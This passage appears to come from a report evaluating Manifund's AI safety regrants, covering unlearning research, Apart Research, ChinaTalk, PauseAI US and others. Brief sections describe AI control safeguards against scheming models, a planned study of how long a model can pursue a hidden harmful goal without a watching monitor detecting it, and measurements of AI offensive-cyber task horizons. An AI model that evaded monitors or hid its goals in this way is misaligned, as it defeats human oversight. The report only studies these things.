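Later research has made unlearning look less secure. Barez, another Manifund grantee, had planned experiments comparing unlearning techniques (Barez, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of unlearning techniques*). With support from Kidd and Hubinger, the project instead produced *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025). One problem it describes is that a model may be able to reconstruct a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it has kept, which a test of individual facts could miss. Other researchers found that filtering hazardous material out of the training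 data was more effective than suppressing the knowledge afterwards, because people can often easily reverse the suppression (University of Oxford, 2025).

Researchers still use WMDP to compare unlearning methods. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, uses it to test a new method, still on Zephyr-7B. That makes the results easier to compare with earlier papers, but Zephyr-7B dates from 2023 and is tiny by current standards, so a good result on it is weak evidence that a method would work on the models that worry people now.

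WMDP is the clearest case here of a grantee delivering what they proposed. The two main parts exist, though it's unclear what NIST did with the research. Li has since worked on evaluations of severe risks from AI, according to Li's website.

The grant's effect is harder to judge. It was meant to pay the consultants and contractors who made the dataset, and it nearly covered the reported cost. But the paper has 57 authors and came out only about two months after the grant, so much of the work must have been under way already. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI were organizing the consortium behind the paper, and one of them might have paid if Manifund had not.

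### Luthien

Kidd gave Luthien $20,000 in April 2025. Jai Dhyani, a former Meta engineer, had founded the organization to develop AI control, the kind of safeguard against scheming models that Apollo planned to test. Most research on control had taken place in experiments, but Dhyani wanted to try control methods on everyday problems, such as coding assistants that occasionally misbehave, and use what he learned to prepare for more dangerous systems.

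Dhyani reported in *Luthien* that he had already raised about $187,000, most of it a $150,000 seed grant from AISTOF. Luthien had one person at the time. Dhyani first thought another $5,000 would let him hire a second, then raised the figure to $100,000 after working through his budget. The University of Washington's innovation office later listed a cofounder, Scott Wofford (UW CoMotion's *Luthien*).

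Luthien produced a free, open-source control platform, which sits between a model and the software that uses it. The project was meant to get such a platform used in practice, and it is unclear whether anyone relies on it. Dhyani describes the platform as earlier work and now runs Separatrix, which tries to give AI systems good reasons to cooperate with people. In Separatrix's *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, he argues that choices made soon will strongly affect whether AI systems help with safety research or work against it.

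Luthien counts as delivered, and Dhyani has changed course. Kidd's $20,000 came after the seed grant and made up about 12 percent of the $170,470 that Luthien received through Manifund. It probably gave Dhyani a little more time to build the platform.

### Papers, citations and downloads as evidence

A paper or working tool is good evidence that a grantee delivered something, but it often doesn't show who funded the work. In their paper on developmental stages, Hoogland and colleagues thank a Google computing program, a fellowship and Lightspeed Grants. They also say "private individuals" sponsored part of Farrugia-Roberts's work, which may refer to Gleave's regrant. They don't name Manifund, so a search of papers for its name would miss one of its best-known results.

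*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites both the paper on stages and an earlier one on measuring the LLC, which shows that researchers working on related questions know about this work. But researchers cite papers for many reasons, including to disagree with them or to acknowledge that they exist. A citation is stronger evidence of influence if the later work would have been difficult without the earlier one, as with papers that test unlearning methods on WMDP, which need a shared set of questions.

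Public usage numbers for software are a rough guide at best. Neuronpedia's code on GitHub had 794 stars (bookmarks) and 98 forks (copies) in April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, but these figures understate its use because most researchers who use the Neuronpedia website need neither. Download counts can overstate use, because automated systems may install the same library repeatedly. SAE Lens has also changed so much since 2023 that its current downloads partly reflect Chanin's work.

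All of these numbers tend to overstate the effect of small early grants, because a successful project attracts more money, people and users while the first grant stays the same size. Dividing Neuronpedia's users by $2,500 would make Chen's grant look extremely cost-effective, but the other funders could claim the same success, as with the 53-fold return on Timaeus. Records from the time of the grant are more useful. Bloom's update shows that two funders let him abandon a project that wasn't going well, just as a more promising technique appeared. That is probably the best argument that their money mattered, and it wouldn't show up in download counts.

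## Training programs and career changes

Training programs are harder to judge than research grants because participants may take years to do useful work and seldom report back. Apart Research, a remote nonprofit that trains newcomers to AI safety, is easier to follow than most because it has raised money through Manifund three times since 2023 and published figures each time.

### Apart Research from 2023 to 2026

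Apart Research runs weekend hackathons, which it also calls sprints, where small teams do a short AI safety project online or at a local site. Apart asked for $50,000 in its first Manifund proposal, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, mostly to pay someone to organize five hackathons. It received $10,000, half from a regrant by Renan Araujo and half from a private donor, Anton Makiievskyi.

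Araujo had already run an Apart hackathon for about 30 people while working for a group that looks for AI safety talent among Brazilian students. One participant who had drifted away from the field returned for the hackathon, led a team, and used the project to get into a research fellowship. Araujo still gave only a tenth of the available budget, expecting the rest to make more difference elsewhere.

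Apart's founder, Esben Kran, later wrote that partner organizations had paid for some hackathons and that the Manifund money helped with the others. The Manifund money can't have covered five hackathons, because Apart has since put the cost of a new one at about $12,500, and Open Philanthropy gave Apart $130,050 for four.

At the end of 2023, Apart Research asked for $164,000 to continue operating for six months and another $84,000 to grow. It received about $17,700 of this.

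The 2025 appeal was more urgent because Apart's funding was due to run out that June. Apart Research (2025) asked for $954,800 to cover a year, nearly three quarters of it for staff. It needed at least $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months. With $120,000 it could survive but expected to cut staff and all its programs. The appeal raised $135,000 on Manifund, including $115,000 from regrantors. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave $100,000 of that. He thought hands-on experimentation was probably the best kind of AI safety outreach and that Apart did it very well.

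In a reply, Apart Research blamed the shortage on how few funders support community-building in AI safety. Gavin Leech, who gave $5,000, made a similar point on Manifund, noting that three of the four comparable groups he named also struggled to get institutional funding. But Apart had raised about $680,000 from large funders (SFF, AISTOF and Open Philanthropy) in the previous 12 months, roughly six times what the regrantors gave.

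According to Apart's reply on Manifund, Kran had become chairman and interim chief executive while the board looked for a successor, and was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister organization.

Apart Research did much better than its budget had suggested. By November 2025, it had about four full-time staff and had organized five more hackathons. One, run with the course provider BlueDot Impact, drew more than 1,000 people and was Apart's largest so far. Another was due in Berkeley at the end of January 2026. Either other donors filled much of the funding gap or Apart needed less than it had said. Ngo's grant probably mattered a good deal that summer, since it made up most of the Manifund total, but it is unclear how much Apart raised elsewhere.

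### What Apart's participant counts measure

Apart has published these running totals:

| Date | Events | Participants | Peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 13 | 900+ | Not given |
| End of 2023 | 19 | 1,248 | Not given |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | 22 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 22 |
| Early 2026 | 55 | 6,000+ | 22 |

The last row comes from a profile of Apart Research on an events site. The paper count seems out of date, because Apart had reported a new paper at a major machine learning conference in November. The participant count is more current, but it mainly measures reach. A $12,500 event with 300 people costs about $42 per participant, and most participants do nothing further with Apart.

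Apart picks the most promising teams from each hackathon for the Studio, a four-to-six-week program where they turn their idea into a research proposal. The best of those teams get a fellowship of four to six months to write a paper. By November 2025, Apart had supported 105 fellows and counted 30 placements at more than 20 organizations.

Thirty placements out of 5,000 participants is 0.6 percent, much lower than Apart's surveys would suggest. In 2023, participants reported that a hackathon had made them 9.15 percentage points more likely to work on AI safety. If that were true of all 5,000, the hackathons would have added about 460 people to the field. The survey result is probably much too high, since people tend to feel ambitious right after a hackathon. It also seems to come from the early events, because Apart used the same figure in both of its 2023 proposals although it had run six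 more hackathons in between.

On the other hand, 30 is probably too low, because local organizers in Paris and elsewhere told Apart about career changes it had not tracked. Yashvardhan Sharma, an early supporter, suggested in 2023 that Apart follow participants' careers, and Kran answered that Apart didn't have the capacity to do so for everyone.

According to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, a local organizer's account, 33 people came on the first day and 25 submitted a report. Only 13 answered the survey before the event, 16 answered Apart's survey afterwards, and 9 answered a shorter one about the hub. Nine of the 13 who answered beforehand had at most taken a course or read about AI safety, so the event reached beginners. There were too few answers to tell how much it changed their plans.

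Apart's individual success stories are more persuasive. Sami Jawhar, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, took part in a hackathon that Apart ran with METR in March 2024. METR then hired him, largely because of his hackathon project, according to Apart. METR had seen his work at the event, so it is clear how the hackathon could have led to the job.

Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, credited Apart's fellowship with one and a half to two years of extra career progress. That would be a large benefit, but Marks apparently expected to reach a similar position eventually even without the fellowship.

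A commenter on Manifund asked Apart how it knew that successful participants wouldn't have done just as well without it. Apart answered that a first-author paper is often critical to a newcomer's career and that its participants were less likely to finish one alone. Its fellows had also reported spending most of their job interviews discussing their Apart research. This is decent evidence that the papers helped them, but someone who can write a publishable paper in a few months might well have found another way to impress an interviewer.

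### The Asterisk and PIBBSS grants

The magazine *Asterisk* received $70,000 in June 2025 for its AI Blogging Fellowship, which was meant to get more people writing about transformative AI. Neel Nanda gave $60,000, intending to fund it fully, and Austin Chen added $10,000. Chen thought there were already some great blogs on the subject but room for more.

The outcome of the blogging program grant is unclear because Manifund's grant records don't list the fellows or their blogs. With that information, the program should be fairly easy to check, since its results are public. A reader could see whether the fellows were still posting a year later and whether people working on AI read and cited them.

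PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, received $25,000 from Leech in December 2025. The grant's title, "General Programs funding or specific funding", doesn't make clear what the money was for. A short project description on Manifund, apparently for PIBBSS, mentions unusual approaches to research and experienced researchers looking for new ideas. Money for general costs is hard to match to particular participants, and a year is a short time for a scientist to change fields.

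Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, an earlier participant, has had the kind of career PIBBSS hopes for. He has a doctorate in quantum optics, was a PIBBSS fellow, and became Apart's research director. All of that happened before Leech's $25,000 grant, so it is evidence about the program but not about what the grant achieved.

### Sean Peters's move into AI safety

Joel Becker spent his first budget on eight small grants. In 2025 he made a much larger one to Sean Peters, who had been a software engineer for about 12 years, most recently at an Australian company that grows meat from cells. Peters was spending about a day and a half a week on AI safety when Becker asked him to apply. Becker gave the full $32,000, enough for Peters to work on AI safety four days a week for three months.

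Becker's reason, given in a comment on Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, was that his colleagues at METR were more excited about Peters than about any other outsider building directly on their work. Because Peters was building on their work, they were well placed to judge him, but they also had an interest in seeing their methods spread.

Peters first planned to study how well AI models can do harmful work in secret. A model would get an ordinary programming task along with a hidden goal, such as breaking into a system, while a second model watched for anything suspicious. Peters wanted to measure the longest hidden task a model could finish without being detected. Becker gave another $41,000 for related work and for a study of ordinary cyberattack tasks. Peters finished the cyberattack study and shelved the rest.

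The project changed course, and Peters did the study with Jack Payne, a recent graduate and its first author. The study became the first major publication of Lyptus Research, the nonprofit Peters founded in Sydney.

The two grants did not cover Peters's costs. His closing report puts the study at about $70,000 and his earlier move into the field at another $20,000. He received $73,000 and used his own savings for part of the difference. In Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, he wrote that the group was out of money and asked for $100,000, including $20,000 in back pay, to keep three people going for two months.

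Becker gave the $100,000 in April 2026, told Peters that Peters's requests were repeatedly too small, and then added the last $50,000 in his own budget. In all, Peters and Lyptus received $223,000 from Becker, nearly two thirds of what he gave away in the 2025 cycle. Peters responded to the criticism by drafting six-month budgets of $300,000 and $600,000. Becker contacted other funders on the group's behalf, but it is unclear whether any of them gave.

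Becker's first grant probably changed how Peters spent his time. Peters had finished an earlier study while employed elsewhere, so he was likely to do some AI safety work without it. He also had two other applications pending, one of them to Open Philanthropy's program for career changes. If Open Philanthropy had funded him, Becker's money would mainly have saved him some waiting. If it had turned him down, he might have kept working on AI safety a day and a half a week, and a study with ten paid experts would have been hard to complete in that time.

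### How long a cyberattack task can AI complete?

Peters borrowed his method from METR, which measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, have the model attempt it, and fit a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A common form of the curve is

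p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls. If b is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model should complete half of the one-hour tasks and a third of the two-hour tasks.

Peters's first study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), used five sets of tasks that ranged from half a second to 25 hours. The best models had a horizon of six minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every five months. Peters called the study a rough research note, written mainly to learn.

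Before starting the follow-up, Peters (2025) described several weaknesses of the original work in *Extending cyber task horizons*. Each model had only one attempt at each task. He had relied heavily on AI to estimate how long tasks took people. All the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players look for hidden text by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. These competitions cover only a small part of what real attackers do.

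The Lyptus study used seven sets of tasks, including two based on vulnerabilities in real software. Ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks took. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists 15 models, from GPT-2 to several released in early 2026, and quotes the main results:

- **Current level:** GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours.
- **Rate of progress:** Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024.
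- **Open models:** GLM-5, the newest model tested whose weights anyone can download, was 5.7 months behind the best closed models.

GPT-2 had a horizon of about 30 seconds in 2019. Going from 30 seconds to 3.1 hours in seven years takes about eight and a half doublings, a long-run rate of about one every ten months.

The absolute numbers are much less certain. The measured horizon rose from six minutes in the first study to more than three hours in the second. That is five doublings in about eight months, far faster than the trend in either study, so most of the jump must come from the change in method. Peters had acknowledged that his estimates of human times might have made the first horizons too low.

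The computing budget mattered nearly as much. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget increased from two million to ten million tokens per task, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That gain equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

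Becker thought the study was careful and compared well with similar work by the UK's AI Security Institute. But he guessed that the newest models could already do nearly all of its tasks, and Peters agreed that they could with larger token budgets. The institute later reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. The study, which took about half a year, was therefore close to obsolete as a test of the best models when it came out, though its record of past progress is still useful.

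Peters also thought isolated tasks could make models look more dangerous than they were, because real companies have people defending their systems. He wanted to compare AI models with professional attackers on the networks of businesses that agreed to be tested. Hiring two professionals for this costs about $30,000 a week, so Lyptus could not have done much of this testing with its bridge funding.

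The method has critics. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data on 228 software tasks using other statistical models. It recommends showing the whole curve of success rates rather than the 50 percent point alone. Peters's case for time horizons was that policymakers can understand them without technical knowledge.

### Finding out what a training program changed

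Payne completed three AI safety programs, TARA, SPAR and ARBOx, before joining Lyptus. Each could fairly list the job as a success, so adding up placements across programs would count Payne three times. The total also would not show whether Payne needed all three programs or would have got the job without any of them.

Another problem with surveys of former participants is that many people don't answer. MATS runs a more selective program than Apart's hackathons and has published more about its alumni. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 78 percent of respondents were working on AI alignment or control. But the 72 respondents were only 46 percent of the alumni from the first four programs, and people with good news are probably more likely to reply. The share among all these alumni could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if none of the others were doing such work,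 to about 90 percent, if all of them were.

Programs could learn more by asking employers, as 80,000 Hours did for its job board. The charity's *Half-year update* reports that it surveyed 91 organizations and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, about a fifth of the top candidates had come through the board. Employers can also say how good the next-best candidate was, which matters because most of the jobs would have been filled anyway. If METR would otherwise have hired someone almost as good as Jawhar, that hackathon added much less than one full researcher to the field.

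Neither kind of survey shows what participants would have done without the program. As with regrants, the simplest check would be to follow applicants who narrowly missed out. They are probably a little weaker on average than those who got in, so the comparison would somewhat overstate the program's effect.

Choosing at random would remove that bias. Clark describes an experiment by researchers at INSEAD and Harvard Business School with 515 startups in an online training program. All of them received the basic program, but only some attended workshops on how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. The startups that attended the workshops were 18 percent more likely than the rest to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

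Apart could do something similar. It says it has more qualified applicants than it can support, so it could hold a lottery among those it rates about equally and check on everyone in the lottery two years later. This would not reduce the number of people it supports.

The main difficulty is getting a large enough sample. Suppose 30 percent of applicants would find AI safety work without the fellowship and 50 percent would with it. A study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and Apart took more than two years to reach 105 fellows. If the fellowship raised the rate only to 40 percent, the study would need about 360 people in each group, so several programs would have to pool their applicants.

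## Advocacy, journalism and policy work

Campaigners and journalists try to change what other people think and do about AI, so a grant to one of them can fail in more ways than a research grant. The project may close, attract hardly any audience, or reach a large audience that does nothing differently. Evaluators can usually find out whether a group still exists and roughly how many people follow it, but it is much harder to find out whether the group changed anyone's decisions. A large audience is poor evidence that it did.

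### ChinaTalk's growth

When Jordan Schneider applied to Manifund in 2023, he had been building ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, part-time for about six years while supporting himself by consulting. ChinaTalk ran on about $35,000 a year from subscriptions and occasional advertisements.

ChinaTalk asked for $150,000 for *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*: $85,000 to pay a full-time fellow for a year, and the rest to replace Schneider's consulting income. As far as he knew, the fellow would be the only researcher in the English-speaking world who covered nothing but China and AI safety. He told Becker that smaller sums would also help, for example by letting him pay guest writers more than the $100 he could then offer.

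Schneider received $37,567 through Manifund, which was about a quarter of what he asked for and too little to hire the fellow. Becker gave $17,550 in five grants, Hubinger presumably gave the $20,000 that arrived in 2024, and the other $17 was a donation.

According to Manifund, the money let Schneider spend less time on consulting. He describes 2025 as his third year of full-time work on ChinaTalk, so he went full-time around the time of the first grant. But he withdrew only $10,000 in the first year and left the rest in his Manifund account until 2024. The $10,000 would not replace a consultant's income for long, so he probably relied on subscriptions or other work as well.

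ChinaTalk has grown a great deal since then:

| Date | Newsletter subscribers | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 26,000 | Schneider and three others, all part-time |
| Early 2025 | 50,000 | First two full-time employees |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 | Schneider and at least four analysts |
| Mid-2026 | 75,000 | Five full-time |

However, ChinaTalk's audience was growing quickly before the regrants. Schneider reported in his proposal that it had grown by 140 percent over the previous year. If he meant subscribers, ChinaTalk gained about 15,000 that year. It gained about 16,000 a year over the next 18 months, then 15,000 in 2025 and 10,000 in the first half of 2026. These figures don't suggest that the regrants made the audience grow faster.

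The regrants may have mattered more for ChinaTalk's survival as a serious project. Schneider worked at a think tank until 2023, and without any outside support he might have taken another job and would probably have continued ChinaTalk only in the evenings.

Other funders later supported ChinaTalk. In early 2025, ChinaTalk (2025) thanked Emergent Ventures (a fast grants program run by the economist Tyler Cowen), Schmidt Futures, AISTOF and Hubinger. Manifund also names Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving. The size of these later grants is unclear, but five full-time salaries must cost many times what the regrantors gave.

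Schneider wrote in ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* (2025) that he still lacked the money to hire. This is partly because he accepts only unrestricted funding. He believes think tanks waste effort on long reports because funders expect them, and he doesn't want a grant to determine what his analysts write about.

That policy has a drawback for anyone who gives to ChinaTalk because of AI safety. In its 2023 proposal, ChinaTalk promised to cover China's debate about AI safety, the abilities of the country's AI companies and the government's response. It has done a lot on the companies and the government's response. About half of the findings in ChinaTalk's *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026) concern AI, but they are mostly about chips, computing power, jobs and schools. The non-AI findings range from purges in the Chinese army to the use of cute mascots in Taiwan. ChinaTalk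 has added to public knowledge of Chinese AI, but it has given much less to donors who wanted a specialist on Chinese views of catastrophic risk.

### What ChinaTalk reported about DeepSeek

Manifund's main example of ChinaTalk's value is its early reporting on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. American technology shares fell sharply a week later, as investors realized that a little-known Chinese lab could compete with leading American labs at low cost.

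ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* had already called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The article is an annotated translation of a long interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It must have appeared by the end of 2024, because ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed it on December 31.

A careful reader could have learned most of what later surprised the markets:

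- An earlier DeepSeek model cost users about one seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Liang said the company still made a small profit at that price.
- The savings came from changes to the design of the model, which cut its memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount.
- A preview of R1 had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several tests of reasoning.
- Liang was not short of money. He said the problem was the American ban on shipping advanced chips to China.

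ChinaTalk brought these details to tens of thousands of English-speaking readers, with notes explaining why they mattered. The details came from an interview with Liang that a Chinese business publication conducted in July 2024 and ChinaTalk translated some months later. Some Western specialists already knew of DeepSeek, and the interview mentions praise from the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis and from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

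It is hard to find anyone who acted on the article, and most of the West was still caught by surprise. Richardson, a former prediction market trader, thought such advance knowledge might have been worth a lot of money to him and concluded that he should pay more attention to ChinaTalk. The episode is good evidence that ChinaTalk's judgment was sound, but weaker evidence that it made a difference.

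ChinaTalk has kept following DeepSeek. In February 2025 it predicted that DeepSeek would suffer from becoming a national champion, because rivals would poach its staff and the government would push it to use Chinese chips. When DeepSeek's V4 model disappointed people in 2026, ChinaTalk blamed these problems. Predicting a lab's problems is a harder test of ChinaTalk's judgment than noticing a promising lab, though this assessment of the forecast comes from ChinaTalk itself.

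### ChinaTalk's access to officials

Who reads ChinaTalk matters more than how many people do. Schneider meets senior American officials to discuss China and technology, and in 2023 he offered to show funders a private list of those he had briefed. Becker saw the list and was impressed. Early in 2025, ChinaTalk reported praise from senators, Cabinet secretaries and senior White House staff. Schneider has since interviewed Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. In July 2026, he was the guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*.

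All this shows that powerful people take ChinaTalk seriously, but not that any of them changed a policy because of it. ChinaTalk hasn't named a rule or law it claims to have influenced.

Some of ChinaTalk's recent research could plausibly help officials decide whether to tighten export controls. Two of its analysts estimated how much AI computing power China has. One added up chip shipments, reports of smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign machines. The other started from how much computing Chinese users and companies seemed to need. Both estimates came to the equivalent of 2.7 to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about an eighth of the world total. ChinaTalk has also advocated policies, such as letting American companies buy ordinary memory chips from China, which it argued would leave Chinese factories with less capacity for the special memory that AI needs.

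If an export rule cited one of these estimates, the influence would be traceable. Little of the credit would go to the $37,550 of early regrants, though, because the analysts joined after other funders had started paying.

### Holly Elmore's grant and the limits on lobbying

In 2023, Holly Elmore left a job researching wild animal welfare to campaign for a moratorium on the most advanced AI. She asked for $85,000 on Manifund to cover six months of salary, travel and events. She raised $5,310 there, including Becker's $2,500. The total would pay her budgeted salary for less than three weeks.

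Elmore thought AI safety had plenty of people working quietly with companies and governments and almost nobody putting pressure on them from outside. In a comment on Manifund (2023), she compared the field with animal welfare, where groups that negotiate with food companies benefit from the presence of louder groups like PETA. She had met people in AI safety who were afraid to annoy AI companies in case they stopped cooperating. She also thought the public was ready to listen, since an open letter calling for a six-month pause had just received wide attention.

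Elmore acknowledged several objections in her proposal. A pause on large training runs might let better algorithms accumulate unused, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. Asking for a moratorium might make smaller measures harder to win, although she expected it to make them easier. Campaigning might also make people in the field less careful about the truth.

The more immediate problem was legal. Manifund is a 501(c)(3), the ordinary kind of American charity, so it can't support or oppose candidates for office. It can lobby, but lobbying must not be a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, a charity can choose to follow a spending limit instead. The limit is 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission each year, with lower percentages above that and an overall cap of $1 million. At most a quarter of the allowance can go to urging the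 public to contact lawmakers about particular legislation.

A charity that spends $440,000 a year could therefore spend up to $88,000 of it on lobbying, including no more than $22,000 on appeals to the public. Much of what campaigners do doesn't count toward these limits. Handing out leaflets about the dangers of AI or protesting outside a company's office isn't normally lobbying, as long as nobody asks for votes on a particular bill.

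The rules affected Elmore's grant because she was an individual without a charity of her own, so any lobbying she did with Manifund's money could count against Manifund's lobbying allowance. Elmore worried that her proposal was out of scope. On July 7, 2023, she rewrote it to include only activities that a charity could pay for, and noted that some of them might still count as lobbying. She set up a separate fundraising page for people who wanted to support her directly.

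It is unclear how much these rules reduced what Elmore raised. Some regrantors may have waited for the legal question to be settled and then lost interest. But charities are allowed to do some lobbying, and most of her plans involved work other than lobbying, so regrantors could have given her far more than they did.

### PauseAI US after the regrant

Elmore later founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. She has written that her 2023 project "evolved into the org", so the connection between the regrant and the group is clearer than in most cases. It's doubtful that the regrant was decisive, because by the time any regrantor offered money, Elmore had already quit her job and received enough to cover two months from a private donor, Greg Colbourn.

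Colbourn's donations mattered even more the following year. PauseAI US had received several of SFF's speculation grants, but it got nothing in SFF's main 2024 round and had money only until the end of the year. It appealed for donations through Manifund and raised $100,000, including $90,000 from Colbourn, the value of one bitcoin at the time. PauseAI US listed 11 other donations, ranging from $50 to $5,000.

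This $100,000 came from private donors, not the regranting program. Manifund was PauseAI US's fiscal sponsor, so it received tax-deductible donations for the group, which didn't yet have charitable status, and charged a 5 percent fee. When PauseAI US gained its own status, it closed the Manifund page to save on fees. Its profile now gives another reason for not working with Manifund, which is that Manifund hired someone convicted in the FTX fraud, but PauseAI US raised that objection after it had left.

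In late 2024 PauseAI US had three full-time staff: Elmore, an operations director and an organizer in Washington who lobbied Congress. It spent roughly $300,000 a year, nearly all of it on salaries. A year later it still had three staff, and Elmore put its budget at $440,000 and hoped to raise $1 million for 2026. The organization had grown from one person with a few weeks' pay, but its budget was still small compared with those of the research groups that regrantors have supported.

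The group has been active for its size. It has organized protests at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It ran workshops to help people write to their representatives while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. It has worked with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose main concern about AI is digital copies of its members. It also joined an attempt to put a version of SB 1047 with strict liability for AI companies on California's 2026 ballot, but at the end of 2024 the organizers were still looking for funding.

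The effects of this work are difficult to trace. The legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Many other groups campaigned for the bill, so even the votes in its favor can't be credited to PauseAI US's letters. Elmore's main goal is to make strong measures seem normal, so that politicians feel safe supporting moderate ones. If that worked, the credit would go to whoever proposed the moderate measures. Opinion polls wouldn't show whether it worked either, because the public already favored a pause when Elmore began.

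PauseAI US is often confused with PauseAI Global, a separate group run by Joep Meindertsma from the Netherlands. In late 2024 the global group had no full-time employees and relied on volunteers. According to Elmore, it had a larger online community and a better website, while PauseAI US concentrated on protests and lobbying in the US. Elmore told a donor that PauseAI US was better run, but admitted she was biased. The global group's protests and members shouldn't count as results of Elmore's grant.

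### Good Ancestors

Becker gave $10,000 toward the running costs of Greg Sadler's Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group. Someone in his network who had already supported Sadler with a regrant suggested the grant. Becker thought Open Philanthropy had more or less decided not to fund the group, though he called the situation complicated.

Good Ancestors has survived for at least three years since then. Its policy results are much less clear. Neither Becker's account of the grant nor Manifund's list of its best regrants mentions a law, budget decision or government commitment that the group helped bring about. That may be because nobody at Manifund has followed Australian politics closely.

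A policy group's influence can be easier to trace than a protest movement's, because parliamentary inquiries publish the submissions they receive and often cite the ones that persuaded them. If a committee adopted a recommendation that only Good Ancestors had made, that would be fairly strong evidence of the group's influence. It would still be hard to connect that influence to Becker's money, because he paid for general costs and not for work on a particular inquiry.

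### Films, videos and AI Digest

In the 2025 cycle, regrantors spent much more on reaching the public than they had in 2023. Manifund's dashboard lists these four projects among others:

| Project | From regrantors | Largest backers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature film on gradual disempowerment | $100,000 | Leech, $97,000 |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | Becker, $72,000 |
| TikTok channel on AI safety | $11,000 | Nanda, $8,000 |
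| "Making God", a documentary on AI risks | $10,000 | Kidd and Abramovitch, $5,000 each |

AI Digest is the only one of the four that clearly has a finished product. It is made by Sage, a small nonprofit that had earlier built the forecasting tool Fatebook. Chen called Sage one of the few groups in AI safety able to make great software. Nanda liked AI Digest's explainer on how fast AI is improving and hoped the money would pay for a better version.

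AI Digest's best-known project is the Agent Village, in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, work toward a shared goal while the public watches. Becker gave AI Digest money four times between July and December 2025, mainly because of the Village. Viewers may see failures that an ordinary test would miss, because the agents have to deal with real websites, one another and their own mistakes over a long period, while most tests use short, self-contained tasks that a computer can score.

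AI Digest therefore counts as delivered, but the site and the Village existed before these grants, which paid to continue and improve them. The dashboard doesn't include visitor numbers, and regrantors justified their grants by the quality of the work, not its audience size. A few hundred researchers and journalists who learned something new about agents might be enough for Becker's purpose.

The film is a much riskier grant. Its director, Petr, had worked with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Leech admired his use of AI in art and confirmed that his methods were more than ten times cheaper than ordinary film production. If so, $100,000 could buy what would normally cost over $1 million, which is still very little for a feature film. The grant's title refers to the film's "development", which in film usually means writing and planning, so the money may have been meant to cover only part of the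 film. Leech mentioned a 12-month timeframe, which would have ended around August 2026.

It is unclear whether the film or "Making God" has been released, or how many people have watched the TikTok videos, so all three projects count as unsettled. Documentaries take a long time to make. $10,000 would also be a small part of most documentary budgets, so the regrantors could claim only a little of the credit if "Making God" succeeded.

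The TikTok channel had the clearest target, stated in the title of its proposal, "Grow An AI Safety Tiktok Channel To Reach Ten Million People". Reaching that many people on $11,000 would cost about $1.10 per thousand. Reaching only a tenth of them would cost about $11 per thousand, which is still cheap. But a person who watches a video for ten seconds may not remember it the next day. ChinaTalk has fewer than 100,000 subscribers, but a handful of them write American export rules or advise those who do. Comparing the two by audience size would make the channel look far better than it probably is.

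A useful report on any of these projects would include figures on how long people watched and what they did afterwards, such as joining a mailing list, taking a course or writing to a politician. Releasing the work on time is the first thing to check, but it is a much lower standard. Regrantors also made a larger grant for public writing, $250,000 to the website AI Frontiers, which launched.

### Do regrantors fund what others find politically awkward?

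Becker set out to find projects that were too small or too politically difficult for other funders. ChinaTalk, Elmore and Good Ancestors all work on politics, and they received $30,050 (59 percent) of the $51,000 he listed. By his account, philanthropists avoided China partly because they knew little about it and partly for political reasons. People in effective altruism, a movement that provides much of the funding for AI safety, were also nervous about anything that might encourage an AI race between the United States and China.

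Becker's notes on ChinaTalk also suggest more ordinary reasons for its lack of funding. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was apparently very enthusiastic about Schneider but too busy to consider grants of that size. Schneider had only just begun to look for donations, having hoped to live on subscriptions. Becker thought he was bad at writing proposals for Manifund's audience, and he hadn't mentioned Muehlhauser's support. Open Philanthropy later funded ChinaTalk, which would be surprising if politics had been the main obstacle, although DeepSeek's success may have made China an easier subject to fund.

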